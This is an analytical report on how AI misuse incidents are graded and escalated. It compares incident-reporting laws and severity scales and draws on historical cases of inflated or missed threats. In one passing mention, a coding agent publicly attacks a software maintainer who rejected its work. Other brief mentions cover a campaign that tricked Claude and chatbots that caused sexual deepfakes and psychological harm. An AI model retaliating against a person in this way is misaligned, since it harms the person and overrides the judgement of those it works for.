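Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed their own procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response, and then tried it on ten cases. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and with what confidence?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, the assessor escalates it at once, even if no harm has followed.
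4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor grades them together.
5. Has harm of a recognised type occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on MIT's five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

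"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, and "alert" means that they should share information or offer help. Assessors discard the rest.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | The GTG-1002 campaign; mass sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; a pro-Kremlin network that planted false stories in AI training data |
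| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. Even for these events, some of the reasoning is hard to follow. Gomez and colleagues report that GTG-1002 met criterion 3, but a cyberattack isn't one of the three things criterion 3 covers, unless tricking Claude counts as a loss of control. The five escalated cases also aren't fully independent, because the two Russian ones share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

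The ricin plot was potentially the deadliest case of misuse on the list, but the procedure discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If a case fails criterion 1, the procedure never applies the criteria for weapons and near misses. Discarding the case makes sense if the aim is to avoid blaming AI without evidence. But AI may still have been involved, and investigators might later find relevant conversations on a suspect's phone. None of the procedure's three outcomes keeps such a case open until then. The accused already had some knowledge of toxicology, which suggests that any uplift was small but has no bearing on whether they used AI.

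In the deepfake case, by contrast, AI's role was obvious but the severity was hard to grade. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, including images of minors. One image might score 2 or 3 out of 5. When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's written descriptions to the wider incident, it still scored no higher than 3 in any category of harm, though it scored 3 in several. The descriptions fit deaths, injuries and financial losses better than distress or loss of dignity. The scale also has no rule for combining categories, so three level-3 harms still count as level 3.

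The assessors then grouped the images under criterion 4, graded the pattern as a whole at level 4 or 5, and escalated it. That is surely the more sensible result, but the paper doesn't explain which category reached level 4 or how many images would have been enough. If the written descriptions go no higher than level 3, the assessors must have relied partly on their own judgement, and another team could have graded the same pattern at 3.

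### Why serious cases go unreported

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that would cause officials to miss serious cases. They didn't apply the AI Act or SB 53 to the ten incidents, so this part of their argument depends on how they read the laws.

Gomez and colleagues first object that most reporting triggers require harm to have occurred. An AI company may see a user get help with a weapon without learning whether the user built it, and the police may find the weapon without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect. They model this on the World Health Organization's disease rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

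The statute mostly supports the paper's reading of SB 53, but the paper cites the wrong definition. In the paper, the theft of model weights counts if it results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage". Property damage appears only in the part of the law that protects whistleblowers. The definition that governs companies' reports requires death or bodily injury, according to AGORA's copy of the law. If a thief used stolen weights only to empty bank accounts, that clause wouldn't oblige the developer to report the theft. California's threshold is therefore higher than the paper suggests, which strengthens the paper's argument.

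The paper also presents 50 casualties or $1 billion as SB 53's general threshold, but those figures come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A single death can be enough under the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. The paper is still right that the law would miss a data breach that caused 10,000 people psychological harm, because it would involve no bodily injury. The EU Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly covers the theft of weights, so companies that have signed the Code have less reason to wait for harm than the paper implies.

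A law that applies only to single incidents can also miss harm that accumulates across them. Ten thousand unconnected frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion, but each would fall far below the $1 billion threshold that SB 53 applies to a "single incident". The EU's rules for financial firms, known as DORA, already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context within a set period.

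The choice of group can determine the grade. Almost any popular chatbot would have a severe incident if the group were everyone who used it for fraud, but almost none would if the group were everyone who used a particular prompt on Tuesday. Grouping cases also requires information that may be scattered. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors linked the Russian influence campaigns to one another, and even complete access to every AI company's logs wouldn't have revealed the connection.

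Some thresholds are also too vague to apply, and others are precise but very high. To report a breach of fundamental-rights law under the AI Act, a company would need to know which obligations count and what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53's $1 billion threshold is easier to check but excludes nearly all incidents. DORA falls between the two, and its measures of a serious failure include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two EU countries and losses above €100,000.

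Experience in other industries suggests that companies exploit unclear rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes how US car makers responded to vague requirements about safety defects by denying that problems were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

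The fourth weakness concerns harms that are not distinct events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress, a problem that did not begin on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues propose that regulators agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and require a report when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require exposure figures, which most counts of misuse lack. It could also miss a service that had always been full of scammers, because its rate would show no abnormal rise. Also requiring a report whenever the rate exceeds a fixed limit would catch such a service.

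The paper leaves out the actor's intent because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because disease reporting works the same way whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent is reasonable when deciding whether to respond, but less so when deciding what rule to make afterwards. The paper also notes that severity scores don't depend on who the victim is, so a fake sexual image of a child scores the same as one of an adult.

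### The cost of a lower threshold

All ten of the paper's cases were prominent or alarming enough to be worth testing. A fairer test would add a few hundred ordinary complaints and count how many the procedure escalated. Without them, the results can't show how many false alarms a more sensitive rule would produce.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that lowering a severity threshold could steeply increase the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm and under 1 per cent did major harm. On those figures, a hospital that switched from collecting only harmful incidents to collecting all of them would have more than five times as many reports to read. Amazon's million false positives at NCMEC came from a deliberately low threshold.

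Harmless incidents can still teach a great deal. The US system for voluntary aviation reporting has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, and because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, pilots can admit mistakes without much fear of punishment. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. An AI scheme might also attract few companies, since AI developers compete fiercely and already resist sharing technical details.

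Mandatory reporting has had some success with serious events. When US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both early warning and accountability as aims of its reporting rules. Few systems combine learning with accountability, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. An official could separate the two by requiring reports of serious harm and collecting reports of near misses through a voluntary channel.

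### High scores and actual attacks

One of the best measurements of the drawbacks of a low threshold comes from software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades software flaws from 0 to 10, according to how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage that could do. Software makers and analysts at the US government's vulnerability database assign most of the scores, and can change them as they learn more about a flaw. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the formula and made major revisions to it in 2007, 2015 and 2023.

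Many organisations repair every flaw that scores 7 or more. FIRST tested that rule in October 2023 by checking which of 139,473 flaws attackers exploited over the next 30 days. It compared the results with those of its Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability of an attack from data such as whether attack code is already public.

| Rule | Flaws to repair | Share of these attacked | Share of all attacked flaws caught |
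|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 65% | 63% |

Flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more were about three and a half times as likely to be attacked as the rest. But the rule of repairing every flaw that scored this high selected 57 per cent of all flaws, and about 96 per cent of those had no recorded attack that month. EPSS cut the work by 95 per cent but missed more than a third of the attacked flaws. FIRST could count only detected attacks, so the true shares of flaws attacked are probably somewhat higher.

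FIRST warns that the CVSS base score measures severity, not risk. Problems arose when organisations treated potential harm as a forecast of actual harm. Threat reports that grade unused malware as severe can lead readers to make the same mistake.

Attacks have a scale of their own. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses the National Cyber Incident Scoring System to decide which incidents its staff should handle first. Staff choose an answer in each of eight categories:

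- the effect on the victim's services;
- what the attacker did;
- where in the network it happened;
- who the attacker is;
- what information the victim lost;
- how hard recovery will be;
- which other sectors depend on the victim;
- the potential impact.

Each answer has a value (v), which staff multiply by the category's weight (w). They add up the results and rescale the total to run from 0 to 100:

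score = 100 × (sum of w × v − lowest possible sum) / (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

Staff can rerun the formula whenever an answer changes, but averaging dilutes extremes. If all eight categories had equal weight, an attack with the worst effect on services and the mildest answer everywhere else would score 12.5, while a middling attack throughout would score 50. Giving the most important categories more weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The attacker's identity also affects the score, so the same damage can rate higher when a foreign state caused it. That is useful for assigning staff, as with Anthropic's additive risk score for banned accounts, but the total doesn't measure harm. CISA doesn't seem to have published any comparison of its scores with the damage that followed, so outsiders can't test them as FIRST tested CVSS.

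### Grades that change

Most incidents get their first grade when the evidence is weakest. Astronomers have long dealt with this problem, because the first estimate of an asteroid's path is always rough. The Torino scale grades the hazard from 0 to 10 by combining the probability that an object will hit the Earth with the energy of the collision. NASA and the European Space Agency calculate the grade from the available observations and update it as more come in.

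In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale, the highest grade so far, with about a 1 in 37 chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Within days, astronomers found it in older images and ruled out that collision. At the time, the scale described levels 2 to 4 as "events meriting concern". In 2005 astronomers changed this to "meriting attention by astronomers", and changed the label for level 1 from events "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". They kept the numerical boundaries the same, but added to the descriptions that further observations will most likely lower the grade to 0.

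The new wording helped readers interpret a grade without hiding anything from them, but it couldn't prevent alarming headlines. In early 2025 another asteroid, 2024 YR4, reached level 3, with a collision probability of about 3 per cent, before falling to level 0 within weeks. Newspapers around the world covered it. The early grades weren't mistakes, because the probability of a collision often rises as astronomers narrow down an asteroid's path, until the Earth falls outside the range of possible paths.

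The first severity grade given to an AI misuse incident is much less certain to become more accurate over time than the first grade given to an asteroid. Astronomers can usually observe the asteroid again, but the logs of a fraud may no longer exist.

Astronomers also measure how much an object adds to existing danger. The Palermo scale is the logarithm of the ratio between the risk from one asteroid and the background risk from all objects of at least the same size between now and the date of the possible collision. A score of 0 means the object is as dangerous as the background, and −2 means it is 1 per cent as dangerous. An asteroid can therefore have one grade for how alarming it is and another for how much it changes the overall risk, and an official needs something similar for AI misuse.

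The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. It covers harm to people and the environment, loss of control over radioactive material inside a plant, and failures of safety systems. A safety system failure that harms nobody can rate no higher than 3, so the scale includes near misses but ranks them below the worst accidents. INES excludes malicious acts, which limits its use as a model for grading AI misuse.

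The country where an event happens assigns the grade. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator gave the accident at Fukushima a provisional 4 on 12 March, a 5 on 18 March and a 7 on 12 April. France's regulator had publicly called it a 6 on 15 March, when the Japanese grade was still 4. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, and the grade rose to 7 in April because the regulator had revised its estimate of how much had escaped, rather than because the accident had grown worse.

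Part of the final increase came from treating three reactors as one event in April, after the regulator had rated each separately at level 5 in March. Another problem was that the scale stops at 7, so Fukushima has the same grade as Chernobyl, although the Japanese regulator estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

Readers could tell from the word "provisional" that the grade might change, but not in which direction or by how much. With a range, such as "at least 5 and possibly 7", people would have known in March how bad the accident might turn out to be, while they were still deciding whether to leave.

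## Inflated and deflated threats in the history of security policy

Outsiders can rarely check the grade given to a recent case of AI misuse, because the logs are private and the offenders haven't talked. Older judgements about missiles, germ weapons and hackers are easier to check, because archives have opened, inspectors have visited the sites, and defectors have described their work. In some of these cases officials acted on a threat that was small or absent, and in others they missed a large one.

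### How scholars define threat inflation

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, start from a simple definition. Elites inflate a threat when they try to create more concern about it than a disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs of it:

1. Someone makes claims that disinterested experts would not find plausible.
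2. Someone consistently asserts the worst case on questions that have little to do with each other.
3. Someone applies a double standard, accepting evidence for the worst case more readily than evidence against it.
4. Someone argues in a circle. The Bush administration, for example, treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

Neither definition depends on how the threat turned out. Analysts whose evidence supported their estimate did not inflate the threat, even if they were badly wrong, and a politician can inflate a threat that later proves real. Deflation means showing less concern than the available evidence justified.

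The main objection is that people usually make these judgements with hindsight. Thrall and Cramer describe a "realist" school that argues leaders can't see into other governments and have to consider the worst case. On this view, most apparent inflation is a disagreement about how much weight the worst case deserves, and people usually can't tell at the time which estimates are implausible. Thrall and Cramer attribute the second point to Ronald Krebs, who debated the Iraq war with Kaufmann in *Selling the Market Short?* (2005).

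The objection is strongest against Kaufmann's first sign, because someone has to decide what a disinterested expert would believe. The other three concern how a person handles evidence, which a careful reader can examine before anyone knows the outcome. It also helps to look for people who had the same evidence at the time and reached a different conclusion, since they had no hindsight either.

Some exaggeration is deliberate. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes how both American parties have long used fear to persuade, and Rosenberg sees rewards as well as risks in the practice. An official who exaggerates a real danger to get a useful law passed may not regret it.

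### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians warned that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. An intelligence estimate from early 1960 projected that they would have 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign.

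There were already reasons for doubt. In April 1960 a working group of analysts from several US agencies concluded that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, and its chairman briefed the director of the CIA. British analysts, working from very similar raw intelligence, also produced more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme.

Better intelligence coverage settled most of the argument. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reproduces the estimate of September 1961, in which US agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even the top of that range was less than a fifth of the lowest projection for mid-1961. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviets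 had deployed their first generation of ICBMs on four launchers at one complex.

The forecasters had been more wrong about the date than about the eventual size of the force. By mid-1964 US agencies counted 205 to 235 Soviet launchers, slightly more than they had once expected for 1961. They had also been roughly right all along about the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. Their September 1961 figure of 250 to 300 launchers for those missiles was essentially the same as June's.

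In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls the ICBM estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The working group's finding and the British figures are evidence that at least the later estimates were not reasonable. But the British did relatively poorly on the shorter-range missiles, so lucky assumptions may partly explain their success with ICBMs.

The Kennedy administration expanded its missile programmes in 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. The evidence that the bad estimate caused this build-up is weak. According to Military Wiki, defence secretary Robert McNamara stated in February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs, yet the build-up went ahead. A CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it", and puts more blame on the shock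 of Soviet successes in rocketry. The CIA had helped to write the estimates, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The effect on the election is equally uncertain. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue could have been decisive, and nobody has shown that this one was.

### Iraq's weapons before 2003

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

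Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from a single Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had told German intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories. US agencies received about 100 reports from him but had almost no chance to question him themselves. The number of reports could make the evidence look overwhelming even though it all came from one person. He later admitted that he had made the story up.

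The agencies dropped caveats when they wrote for the public. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared their classified estimate with the unclassified paper they had released in the same month as the estimate. The public paper omitted phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions read as facts, and most of the detail about who disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau had rejected the nuclear judgement, and specialists at the Department of Energy thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably for rockets. The committee concluded that the public paper misrepresented the agencies' own views.

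The British government published a dossier saying that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. Some newspapers took this to mean missiles that could hit British bases in Cyprus. Lord Butler's official review found in 2004 that the intelligence probably referred to battlefield munitions, and that the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining this.

Contrary evidence was available before the war. Kaufmann points out that the October 2002 estimate also judged Saddam Hussein unlikely to attack the United States with such weapons unprovoked. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, carried out several hundred inspections and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that he had seen no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

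Scholars and inquiries disagree about who was responsible. Kaufmann, writing before the main inquiries reported, argues that the agencies were not to blame and officials chose whichever assessments suited a policy they had already adopted. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies were wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, and found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgements. But the commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. The Senate committee examined this in 2008 and found that most official statements about weapons matched the agencies' judgements but left out the disagreements, and that statements suggesting a partnership with al-Qaeda went beyond the intelligence. The agencies therefore seem to have inflated the weapons threat first, and officials then inflated it further.

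The link to policy is better documented for Iraq than for the missile gap. The weapons were the main public argument for the war, and deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz later said that officials had settled on them as "the one issue that everyone could agree on". At least ten members of Congress explained their support for an invasion in hearings by citing the analyst Kenneth Pollack, who had written in a book that Saddam Hussein was almost impossible to deter. Accurate estimates might not have prevented the war, however. If Kaufmann is right that the president and his advisers wanted a new regime in Baghdad from early 2001, the estimates helped them win support for a decision they had reached for other reasons.

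### A water pump and a laptop

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman checked the computer logs and found that someone had connected from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The state's fusion centre, an office where local and federal agencies share intelligence, reported that hackers had broken in and damaged the pump. After a security consultant made the report public, news outlets described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to destroy equipment at an American utility.

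The person in Russia was a contractor who had helped set up the system. The district had asked him to look at some data while he was there on a family holiday, and he had logged in under his own name. Nobody who wrote the report had called him. Federal investigators dismissed the claim within about two weeks, but by then the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had repeated it in its own report. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2012 that the burned-out pump was almost the only accurate detail in the early reports. The documented consequence was a wasted investigation, and no law or budget is known to have depended on the claim.

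Five years later, much the same thing happened with Vermont's power supply. On 29 December 2016, DHS and the FBI published technical details of a Russian hacking operation that they called Grizzly Steppe, including a list of suspicious internet addresses. The next day, a worker at the Burlington Electric Department checked his Yahoo email and set off an alert because his laptop had connected to one of those addresses. The utility reported the alert to the federal government, and officials told the Washington Post. Greentech Media's *Russian Hackers Penetrated U.S. Electricity Grid Through a Utility in Vermont* preserves the Post's original headline and opening lines, in which the paper reported a "penetration of the nation's electrical grid".

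The laptop had no connection to the grid. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a reprint of the Post's own follow-up, reports that at least 30 per cent of the addresses on the government's list were commonly used sites, including servers run by Yahoo and Amazon. The government had warned in the same document that some of the traffic might be legitimate. Investigators found criminal software on the laptop, but it did not appear to be related to Grizzly Steppe.

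The utility had added to the confusion. In its first statement, on the Friday, the Burlington Electric Department (2016) said it had "detected the malware" in one laptop. A day later it said that officials had leaked inaccurate information and that reports of a hack were false. In a further statement to its customers, it described the finding as suspicious internet traffic.

Politicians reacted before the correction. Vermont's governor called Vladimir Putin a thug who had been trying to hack the grid, according to MPR News' *U.S. officials say Russia hacked a Vermont utility* (2016). Senator Patrick Leahy said the discovery went beyond "electronic joy rides", as WBUR (2016) reported. President Obama had announced that week's sanctions the day before the story appeared, so the story didn't cause them. Some officials feared at the time that companies would stop reporting suspicious activity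 in case someone leaked it, which is a more plausible harm.

Such attacks do happen, despite these two false alarms. The Kleinman Center (2017), an energy policy institute, noted soon afterwards that hackers, presumably Russian, had brought down part of Ukraine's grid in December 2015. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours.

### The trillion-dollar figure

In a 2009 press release, the antivirus company McAfee announced that businesses had lost more than $1 trillion to data theft and cybercrime in a year. The figure did not appear in the report that the release was promoting, which McAfee had commissioned. When ProPublica investigated in 2012, McAfee said it had extrapolated the figure from the report's data. According to the press release, the surveyed companies had estimated their combined losses of intellectual property at $4.6 billion, so more than 99 per cent of the trillion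 came from the extrapolation.

Among the researchers who had worked on the report, Eugene Spafford of Purdue University was "kind of appalled" and Ross Anderson of Cambridge called the number's intellectual quality "below abysmal", according to Techdirt's *The Stats Used To Support Cybercrime 'Threats' Just As Bogus*.

President Obama nevertheless used the figure in a speech on cybersecurity in 2009. SecurityWeek reports that General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, was still using it three years later, as were Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, the sponsors of a cybersecurity bill that the Senate did not pass. Use of the number by the most senior officials is therefore well documented, but there is little evidence that it changed what they did.

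Estimates of cybercrime losses usually begin with a survey, and a few answers can supply most of the total. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 adults what they lost to online crime last year and apply the answers to a population of 200 million, so that each respondent stands for 200,000 people. Nineteen respondents report losing $500 each, and one claims to have lost $50,000. That one claim adds $10 billion to a total estimate of $11.9 billion.

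| Answers | Sum in the survey | Estimate for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people at $500 | $9,500 | $1.9 billion |
| One person at $50,000 | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| All 20 | $59,500 | $11.9 billion |

One unverified answer accounts for 84 per cent of the total. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the correct estimate would be $2.9 billion, about a quarter of the published one. Mistakes in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a real 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, researchers threw out two answers that looked wrong. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to a total of $15.6 billion.

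The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1 per cent of people are victims and another 1 per cent invent a loss, half of the reported losses are false. People who have suffered a crime may also be more willing to answer questions about it. If victims are five times as likely to respond, the survey will find about five times the true rate.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that errors in the answers push totals up, but gaps in the sample often push them down. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a country's 200 million adults loses $50,000, and that nobody lies about it. The 20,000 victims lose $1 billion in total. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one victim, in which case it would estimate losses at $10 billion or more. Otherwise it would estimate them at zero. Most honest surveys of such a crime would therefore come out too low and a few far too high, and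 the high ones seem more likely to make the news.

A reader can check for this problem by comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the middle victim. In the example, the mean is $2,975 and the median is $500, a ratio of about six. Florêncio and Herley take a ratio above roughly four as a sign that the survey would need an impractically large sample, and they would discard any estimate published without a median or some other measure of concentration. The FBI's online crime complaints at the time had a ratio of 9.7.

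They did not examine McAfee's survey, so their argument shows how a total like the company's can arise, but not whether this one arose that way. Better measurement is possible. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*, Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 11,953 Americans. A sample of that size would contain about 240 victims of a crime that affects 2 per cent of people, instead of 20, although even 240 is few if a handful of them suffer most of the losses.

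McAfee later sponsored a more careful study, in which CSIS (2013), a Washington think tank, put the cost of malicious cyber activity to the US economy at $100 billion a year. Larger totals still circulate. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the firm's prediction of $10.5 trillion in damages worldwide for 2025, a figure it has been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015. The prediction can be no more reliable than that starting figure, which a blog post titled *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* traces to a single post on Microsoft's website.

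### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. As late as November 1990 they accounted for all the nuclear material Iraq had declared. Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but most analysts thought it was still years away.

After the war, inspectors discovered a huge secret programme that had been enriching uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic devices that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. Analysts had been watching for purchases of modern equipment such as centrifuges, and few had expected anyone to revive the older method, much of which was described in published literature. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not enter.

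The inspectors had reported accurately on the declared material, but their reports said very little about whether Iraq had a secret programme. How much a clean inspection should reassure anyone depends on the chance (d) that it would have found a programme if there was one. If p is the probability of a programme before the inspection, the probability afterwards is:

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a hidden programme exists at 50 per cent, and then an inspection finds nothing. If the analyst thinks the inspection had a 90 per cent chance of finding such a programme, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent. If the inspection had only a 10 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to 47 per cent. Visits to declared rooms at one site were much closer to the second case. By early 2003, UN inspectors were going wherever they chose, including to sites that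 US intelligence had suggested, so their failure to find anything should have been given far more weight.

Inflated threats can be hard to recognise. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush told troops in Saudi Arabia that people who measured Iraq's timetable for building a nuclear weapon in years might be seriously underestimating the threat. He was trying to build support for a war, and critics suspected him of exaggerating. In 1995, Iraq admitted that it had started a crash programme in the second half of 1990 to make a bomb from its reactor fuel. The programme might not have succeeded quickly, but Bush's warning was closer to the truth than the more relaxed estimates.

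Because of this underestimate, most of the programme survived the bombing: the planners did not know where it was. According to the US Air Force's official study of the air war, they had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than 20 sites. The discovery also changed inspection rules, and since 1997 countries have been able to sign a protocol that gives the IAEA access to undeclared places.

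### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and promised to give up germ weapons. It then greatly expanded its work on them, largely through Biopreparat, a new organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. Satellites could photograph suspected weapons plants, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because its leaders doubted that such weapons were useful, so it was natural to assume the Soviets had similar doubts.

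One large clue came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. US intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, and Washington raised the matter publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because people do catch anthrax that way. The KGB confiscated hospital records, and in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and persuaded several leading American scientists of the official account. The US government had also damaged its own credibility by accusing the Soviets of supplying toxin weapons, known as "yellow rain", in South-East Asia. Sceptical scientists concluded that the yellow rain was bee droppings.

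President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later, a team that included Matthew Meselson, one of the scientists who had found the meat story plausible, published a map of the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that was downwind of the laboratory on one particular day.

By then defectors had revealed the size of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989 and described work on weapons that included plague. The following year the British and American governments confronted Soviet leaders only in private, because they wanted Mikhail Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. That decision is well documented, but it followed an accurate warning. It is harder to show that the earlier underestimate changed policy. Governments had agreed the convention's text before Biopreparat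 existed, though some people blame the underestimate for the convention's lack of inspections.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. The group had been trying to make biological and chemical weapons for about five years.

Several of Aum Shinrikyo's early attacks failed so completely that nobody recognised them as attacks. In the summer of 1993 the group sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials inspected the outside of the building and treated the smell as a nuisance. Years later scientists tested a stored sample and found a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease.

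A grader in 1993 who counted only realised harm would have recorded a bad smell. Potential harm would also have been low, because better spraying could not have made that strain deadly. Neither grade would have reflected the alarming fact that a well-funded group had tried to commit mass murder and was likely to try again with something else.

In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Police searched the home of a local man who had raised the alarm and kept chemicals, and newspapers treated him as the culprit while his wife lay in a coma. By the end of that year, investigators had found traces of a sarin by-product in soil near the group's compound, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. Police planned to raid the group's premises on 22 March, but the group expected a raid and attacked the subway on 20 March.

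The delay cost lives, but underestimating the danger was only one reason for it. Police in different prefectures shared information poorly, the authorities hesitated to act against a registered religious organisation, and making sarin was not a crime in Japan until parliament banned it a month after the attack. A Senate investigation later in 1995 found that American agencies had paid the group almost no attention, even though it had bought equipment in the United States and preached about a coming war with that country.

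The attack then became a standard example in warnings that terrorists would soon kill thousands with such weapons. Aum's history only partly supports these warnings. The group had trained scientists, tens of millions of dollars and years without serious interference, yet it produced impure sarin and released it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas.

### Mechanisms that the cases share

The same few mechanisms appear in most of these cases, and each of them can distort a threat in either direction:

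| Mechanism | Made a threat look larger | Made a threat look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Lost caveats | Officials cut "we judge" from the public paper on Iraq | People took "all declared material is accounted for" to mean that Iraq had no secret programme |
| Counts without denominators | McAfee published a total without showing how few answers lay behind it | Inspectors gave clean reports on some sites without knowing how many existed |
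| Interested sources | The Air Force, which would operate new US missiles, gave the highest estimate of Soviet ones | Soviet officials explained the Sverdlovsk deaths |
| Slow correction | Officials were still citing $1 trillion in 2012 | Moscow admitted the military's role after 13 years |
| Misread absence of evidence | Analysts took Iraq's empty sites as a sign of good concealment in 2002 | Analysts took quiet inspections as reassurance in 1990 |

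The first two also distorted the figures for AI-related reports to NCMEC and for ransomware in the withdrawn MIT paper.

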